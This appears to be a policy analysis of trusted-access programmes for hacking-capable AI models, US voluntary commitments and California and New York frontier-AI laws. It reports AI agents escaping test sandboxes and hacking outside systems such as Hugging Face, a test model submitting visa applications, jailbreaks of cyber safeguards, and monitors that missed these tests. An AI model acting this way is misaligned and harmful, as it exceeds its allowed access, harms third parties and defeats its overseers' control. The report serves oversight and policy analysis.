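Some models are too dangerous to release to everyone but very useful to the people who fix software. *Trusted access* gives only vetted users such a model's full hacking ability, in the hope that they will find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

Limiting access to trusted users can fail if an approved user misuses the model or lets an attacker in. It can also fail if fixes arrive too late.

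### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for defensive work, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share as much as they could of what they learned.

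In May, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to the rules on sharing in a letter to Dario Amodei, writing that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure terms amid pressure from lawmakers and others, who feared that smaller organisations would lose out.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

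Anthropic was also using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 91 per cent as real, but only 62 per cent as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75 of the flaws, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

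How much they have fixed since then is disputed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. The ledger appears to cover Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software and to leave out most of what the partners found in their own software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly gives 217 as the total for the whole project, when Mozilla alone fixed more.

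The ledger is also unreliable. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The newest count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), is 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. In May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, it was 97 patches for 1,596 flaws. If the counts are comparable, the share patched rose from 6 to 12 per cent in six months, which is better than the ledger indicates but still slow.

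After the May report, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was refusing to release details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could publish how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. That number would be much better evidence about Glasswing than an open-source ledger.

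### From fifty partners to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also acknowledged that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

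A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but new classifiers passed its cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which did not have those cyber safeguards. Anthropic now considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Its evidence included more than 1,000 hours of attempts by outside bug hunters, none of whom found a *universal jailbreak*, a single trick that works on many kinds of request. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The June shutdown came days later, over what officials described as a narrow jailbreak, and the search for universal jailbreaks had provided only weak evidence about narrow ones.

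Access widened again on 21 August, when some customers became able to use Mythos 5 through security products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This seems right, but the scanning product is meant for code the customer owns, and anyone can copy open-source code, so an assessor should ask how Anthropic checks ownership.

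On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of direct access and began moving Glasswing members into the highest level. An independent researcher who passes the checks can now use a Mythos model with fewer cyber safeguards, six months after Anthropic thought that access for about 50 organisations was enough.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which since August has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI describe similar current arrangements.

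| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organisations only | Red Team Access, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs approval beyond Red |
| Work for outside customers | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |

Both companies check applicants' identities. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their business registration. A firm that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence of its security work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and says that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission. Since September it has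 required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

The difference between Blue and Red was large when OpenAI introduced them. OpenAI tested how often its models would answer advanced requests, such as how to get past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary access and 2 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 per cent with Red. Blue removed the classifiers around Sol, but the model itself still refused. An assessor with limited time should therefore concentrate on Red. OpenAI has tightened Blue as its models have improved. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra.

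OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme allows only authorised, defensive work on systems that customers own or have permission to test. The contract, which appears in English on the Romanian version of the application page, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, makes customers responsible for everything done with their credentials and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund, and they must cover claims from third parties if they break the terms. These terms are a much weaker deterrent for a criminal using a shell company than for a bank. OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

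### What an assessor would check

An assessor could first review a sample of accepted and rejected applications to see whether the company applies its rules consistently. The assessor could then separate the conditions that software enforces from those the applicant only promises to meet. For example, if an Anthropic customer exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic mostly relies on the applicant's word about background checks and company-controlled devices.

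Admission to a programme therefore does not show that a user is secure. Even a small risk per member adds up. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, and that these risks are independent. With 50 members, the chance of at least one such intrusion in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent.

With 200 members, the chance of at least one intrusion is 87 per cent. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools, and at that scale some intrusions are practically certain. Outsiders had already reached Mythos through a vendor when the programme was small. Vetting can keep the number of bad users low, but a large programme also has to catch those who get in.

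A company needs records to catch trusted users who misuse its models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it introduced a rule that it would keep business customers' data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days and log every time staff looked at it. Thirty days may be too short, since Anthropic took up to seven months to discover what its own models had done in tests. Some customers are exempt from data retention. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to combine zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible customers will be able to store the data on cloud systems they control, so an assessor should ask whether a dishonest customer could delete it before anyone investigated.

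Records are not enough, because an approved attacker may look just like an approved defender. Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester's requests to a model may be identical to an attacker's. The tester has the system owner's permission, but the developer usually can't tell that from the conversation. OpenAI's reporting rule helps when someone steals a member's password, but it doesn't help against members who misuse their own access.

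An assessor could test how well a company detects misuse by asking a few approved users to act it out against practice systems, without warning the monitoring staff. The test would measure how many of these testers the company caught, how long it took, and how many honest users it suspended by mistake.

Vetting users also does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Approved users run agents with reduced safeguards, as did the testers in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI advises members to isolate their agents, define which systems the agents may access and use an automatic reviewer for risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training can supplement isolation but not replace it.

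Before each expansion of access, the company should have to report the results of the previous stage, including how many accounts it suspended, how many intruders it found and how quickly it found them. The thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found are good evidence that defenders benefit from the model, but they don't show that the company can keep it away from attackers.

### How long other models take to catch up

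Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Open-weight models are the biggest concern because nobody can withdraw them or monitor every copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

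If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this inference because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. In July, Kimi K3 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6 had, but not nearly as far as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in that comparison, was therefore about five months behind and had not reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict access.

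According to The Decoder, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, both freely available models, produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench. The ability that had made Mythos alarming was therefore still scarce in July. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in arguing that freely available models are already so useful for attacks that limiting access to a few closed ones no longer makes sense.

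The argument is stronger for less demanding attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either.

Cheaper models can also make up for some of their weakness by trying more often. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports research by the security company XBOW on models including GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Six months earlier, such models tended to get lost in long tasks. By August they could complete many of them, and their low price let users run them repeatedly. By AISI's figures, a long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese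 model. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition wouldn't help with steps the model can't do at all.

Other closed models caught up much faster, including GPT-5.5, which took only weeks, though its public version had safeguards. Anthropic therefore led its main competitor very briefly, but defenders probably had a head start of several months over criminals.

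### Are a few months enough?

A flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms and reports it, the maintainer writes a patch, and every user installs that patch. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so if the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

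Consider a hypothetical flaw in software that controls water pumps. It waits eight weeks for someone to confirm and report it, and the maintainer takes two weeks to fix it. The water company installs updates every 13 weeks and has just missed the fix. The total is:

8 + 2 + 13 = 23 weeks, or a little over five months.

That is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, so the company may or may not be safe in time. Most of the delay comes from checking the flaw and installing the update, and a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't necessarily speed up either step. A 13-week cycle is plausible, since few operators in the survey IAPS cites patched even monthly.

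Anthropic and VulnCheck count a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, so their figures overstate how many users are protected. Releasing a patch can even increase the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Researchers therefore customarily wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. If there is no patch, they publish 90 days after finding the flaw. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. That may push maintainers to act faster, but it will hurt users of software whose maintainers can't keep up.

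VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. In Garrity's September comparison, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. This is good evidence that Anthropic's early numbers overstated the danger. VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, but this is much weaker evidence, because attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

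Restricted access probably gave useful time to organisations like Mozilla, which can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to its users. It did much less for volunteer projects with a long queue of reports, and for water companies that rarely update their software. Funding the people who write and install patches would help these groups more than further access to models. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security partly meets this need, but it provides credits for using Claude, which projects can't use to pay maintainers.

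### Who gets protected first

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had excellent security teams. A small hospital had no chance of joining. Anthropic's best reply is that the hospital uses the partners' software, so a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects it too. This is a good reply for widely used products, but not for a program that a local firm wrote only for that hospital.

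Countries outside the first group had a similar complaint. The June expansion helped, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, also got access. But the more than 15 countries with access are still a small fraction of the world. The June shutdown also showed that a government can cut off foreign users overnight, so a country that relies on an American model for its defence would be wise to have an alternative.

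Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. Individuals can apply to the lower tiers, and OpenAI offers $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. Approved partners can build OpenAI's cyber models into products and services for other organisations. This is probably the most practical route for a hospital with one IT manager, who would not have time to use a specialised hacking model.

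These improvements still leave private companies deciding whom to protect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first Glasswing partners, and all three also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. This is not evidence of favouritism, because so many people depend on their software that any sensible official would have chosen them too. The harder cases are the organisations that narrowly miss selection. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days but cannot appeal to an outside body. The government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, which adds a check on the company but also gives officials a way to favour their friends.

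Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and consider how many people would be harmed by leaving an applicant out. It would be slower than a company, so it would need a faster process for emergencies.

Safeguards meant for attackers may also block defenders who are not in a programme. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Hugging Face reportedly turned to an open-weight model for this reason while it was under attack. Hugging Face could also run that model without anyone's permission.

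Trusted access can solve this problem only for organisations that join before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions are currently taking longer because of high demand. Even two days is too long for a company with an intruder in its network. Developers could approve hospitals, utilities and incident-response firms in advance, and run drills to check that the approved accounts work. Defenders should also keep a capable open-weight model ready on their own computers, in case the approved model refuses a request or a government switches it off.

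## What do voluntary commitments ask companies to show?

Under a June 2026 executive order, AI companies can ask the US government to help choose who gets a dangerous model first. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. Companies can decline to take part. No federal agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so the government gets most of its evidence by agreement with the companies.

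The US government has sought voluntary commitments mainly through CAISI's testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreements and the order mostly produce evidence of what a model can do. Only the accord asks companies to check that they can contain the model, and the companies report the results to their own boards.

### CAISI's testing agreements

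CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Both are memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding.

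In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its work under them includes testing models before deployment and "targeted research" on capabilities and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies may give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

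Tests of such models show what the models can do, not whether a company can contain them. As announced, the agreements cover the models but not the networks on which companies keep and test them, and a weakness in OpenAI's own network let its agents reach Hugging Face. CAISI can also test whether a finished product's safeguards work, as it did with Kimi K3, but that would provide evidence about misuse, not about the company's sandboxes.

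If CAISI finds something alarming, it can warn the developer and other officials, but the developer decides what to do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a short summary of the official announcement. It would be more useful to know how many of those evaluations led a company to delay or change a model.

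CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported in May that its previous director, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the job after four days.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full title of Executive Order 14409, gives the leading role to the NSA. It describes a process with four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
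2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Some summaries, including the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), place the third step 30 days before *public* release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which was never generally released. Under the order's wording, the government could have seen it before Anthropic's partners did. But the 30 days would still not apply to a model its developer never plans to release.

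The benchmark measures only capability, so a company that tests its model on an isolated network gets the same result as one that leaves internet access on by mistake. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk in connection with covered models, but as conditions on the government's access. These conditions seem meant to stop officials from leaking a company's model, not to assess whether the company itself might leak it.

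A high score only makes the model a covered frontier model, after which the developer can offer early access. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company can't use it to sue over a designation it disputes.

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Cutting this to 30 days addressed some of the industry's complaints about delay but left less time to test each model.

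Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the framework tests offensive hacking ability, that participation is voluntary and that officials were already discussing the next steps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have reportedly taken part. This gives outsiders very little information, and the senators who wrote to the administration that week were right to ask for its public standards.

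The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, because the criteria are classified. Outsiders also can't comment on the criteria, as they usually can when the government sets a standard. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, the government could probably describe the threshold in a sentence or two without helping anyone cheat, much as OpenAI describes its Critical level.

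The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This part could matter more to a company whose model escapes, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to consider whether their own agents might exceed their authorised access. But careless developers face much less risk under the order than criminals do, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face.

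### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

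The text fits on one page. It asks each company for four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives almost word for word:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
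3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Of all the terms in these arrangements, the clause on hacking comes closest to a containment requirement. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies even to models that a company never plans to sell. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

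The clause is also vague about whose intent counts. If a criminal tricks a model into attacking a bank, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. A company could read the clause as covering only models that misbehave on their own, and its auditor might then never look at jailbreaks.

The auditor's question has a similar weakness. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitors may well have been operating as intended, but OpenAI had not intended them to cover the tests from which its agents escaped. An auditor who stuck to the literal question could therefore have passed the monitoring a few weeks before the attack. A good auditor would have noticed the gap and might also have found that agents were already reaching the internet.

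None of the four layers includes protection against theft of the weights. The omission is surprising if, as the *Financial Times* reported in December, two of the signatories are at or below RAND's level 3.

The accord doesn't define "independent" or say what qualifications an auditor needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she stands to benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is a good one. An "evaluator" could be a firm that already runs the company's hacking tests. Irregular, for example, ran such tests for three of the six signatories, and its mistakes caused some of the incidents. However skilled its staff are, Irregular would be a poor choice to audit whether those tests were properly isolated.

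### The first deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House announced one. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates remain voluntary, and none is a deadline for an auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

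The companies could meet some of these deadlines with little new work. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the accord's practices when they signed it. For example, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, and Anthropic has arranged for METR to review its incidents. If a company announces in January that it has a safety team and an auditor, that will therefore be weak evidence that anything has changed.

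The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, with auditors due a month before the standards they might audit against. This could work well if the auditors get to criticise the drafts. But the standards are internal, so each company may write its own, and six auditors could all report full compliance with very different standards.

The December announcement also replaced the accord's word "unintended" with "unexpected". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as wanting controls so that models don't access systems in "unexpected" ways. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems more than half the time in one test, so another attack by the same model would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The change is probably just loose drafting, but an auditor should use the accord's wording.

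The accord does not tie the audits to model releases. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November, after signing it and before the deadline to hire an auditor.

### Reporting incidents

The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is planning a reporting system that may give the government better evidence of containment. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

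Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the system, which should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders' warning therefore carries no stated penalty. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists "model control and accountability" as one of that report's three subjects.

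Incident reports have an advantage over audits because they describe what a model did on real systems. But a company can only report incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own.

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick message could help, provided that the American company had told its own government first. The channel wouldn't show that either country's models are contained.

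### Who sees the evidence, and what happens next

| Arrangement | Evidence it asks for | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Mainly capability, sometimes safeguards | CAISI and the developer, unless they publish it | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | The NSA, other agencies and the developer | Designation, then up to 30 days of government access if the developer agrees |
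| White House Accord | Capability, and whether controls work | The company's own team, auditor and board committee | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
| Planned incident reports | Failures of containment | The government | A warning, with no stated penalty |

The government therefore sees the evidence about capability, but most of the evidence about containment stays inside the companies. An official could ask the NSA whether Astra could break into a bank, but would have to ask OpenAI whether its new sandboxes would contain a model.

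### What became of the 2023 commitments

Five of the accord's six signatories had made similar promises before. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included security testing, partly by independent experts, and safeguards against insider threats, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September.

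The companies were to keep the eight commitments until regulations covered "substantially the same issues" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Three years later, most leading developers were signing another voluntary document instead.

Working with three colleagues, Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched what they had promised. OpenAI did best, with 83.3 per cent, but the average was only 54 per cent. On the security of model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about:

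16 × 17 ÷ 5 ≈ 54 per cent.

The study counted only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and preferred not to describe how. But the commitments were supposed to give the public some assurance, and for most of the companies, the public had no way to tell whether they had kept the one on securing weights.

The 2023 promises were also more specific than the accord on this point, since they at least mentioned model weights. Companies disclosed little about that fairly clear promise, so they are unlikely to disclose much more about "robust" internal controls. The study's recommendations include clarifying underspecified commitments and improving public transparency, both of which the accord needs.

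### Are voluntary terms good enough?

Voluntary terms are quick to set. Officials had a testing framework two months after the June order, and the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. Voluntary terms are also easy to change, which is useful when the hardest cyber test in Britain can go from unsolved to solved within months. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

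Cooperation may also produce better evidence. A willing company can lend CAISI its engineers and explain how to get the best performance from a model, while a company acting under orders might provide only the minimum and have its lawyers answer questions.

The government's 2024 voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have outlasted a mandatory rule. An executive order from Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. A statute would have been harder to revoke, so this is better evidence against governing by executive order than against making rules mandatory.

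Promises can also acquire some legal force. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join a voluntary scheme, it may become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. A hospital that sued a developer after an attack could then ask why the developer had skipped an audit that its competitors accepted. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* also notes that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards. It argues for independent bodies that hold companies to such standards, as in advertising. BBB National Programs has an interest in this argument because it runs such schemes, but its distinction between a voluntary review and a body that can hold a company to account is useful.

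The main objection to the accord is that it sets no definite consequence for a company that fails to meet its commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called the document only "a start". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer is an internal team that finds problems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing this, but they lacked the power to make executives listen.

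Companies can also decline to take part. Microsoft and Amazon declined to join the accord, and Anthropic skipped AISI's tests of Mythos 5.1. The developers who most need outside checks may be the least likely to volunteer for them.

The government can shut down models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. That power makes the voluntary system worse in one respect, because a company that shares a worrying result can't predict whether officials will thank it, ignore it or take its product off the market. It might prefer not to run the test. Published rules about what follows from a bad result would encourage companies to be honest, even if some of the consequences were unpleasant.

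Publication would also make a voluntary promise harder to break. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would take a month to fix, at a cost of $300 million in lost sales. If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 10 per cent chance that the public finds out, which would cost it $1 billion in lost business. The expected cost of ignoring the auditor is:

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million.

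A company that cared only about money would ignore the auditor unless it had promised to publish the auditor's findings. In that case, the public would almost certainly find out, and ignoring the findings would cost about $1 billion, much more than fixing the fault.

These figures are invented, and executives care about more than money, but the example suggests an easy improvement to the accord. By 31 January, each company could publish its minimum standards, its auditor's name, what the auditor may examine and a date for a public summary of the findings. Congress would not need to pass a law for this, and a company that refused would at least have to explain why.

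## What could the law require before a release?

No American law requires a developer to prove that it can contain a model. California and New York have passed laws that make AI companies publish safety plans and report some incidents. The European Union's rules go further but may not cover a model that its developer never releases. In 2026, members of Congress and AI companies proposed several stronger laws, but none had passed by early December.

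### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use.

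Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, it normally has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for security, but it does require a company to describe its security and keep to that description, so Booth's statement in July that no laws govern the security of internal deployments is slightly too strong.

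California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. This gives the developer's promises some legal force, but also a reason to promise little. A cautious lawyer would prefer "We isolate test networks as appropriate" to "We disconnect every test network from the internet" because the vaguer promise is harder to check and harder to break.

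The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53. It requires frameworks to go into "detail" and raises the maximum fine to $3 million after a first violation. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about safety.

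New York's legislature first passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reports that it would have banned the release of models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required outside audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor negotiated changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

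Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is a poor guide to how well the model can hack. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can produce an equally dangerous model with computing power below the legal limit. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition each year from January 2027, and it should probably recommend adding a capability test.

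### Which incidents companies must report

The two state laws' disclosure requirements are a little broader than Booth reported. Booth wrote that they apply only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. But the statutes list four kinds of "critical safety incident", in nearly identical words, and only one of the four depends on actual harm at that scale.

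| Reportable incident | Harm required | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from an event on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None | Arguably |

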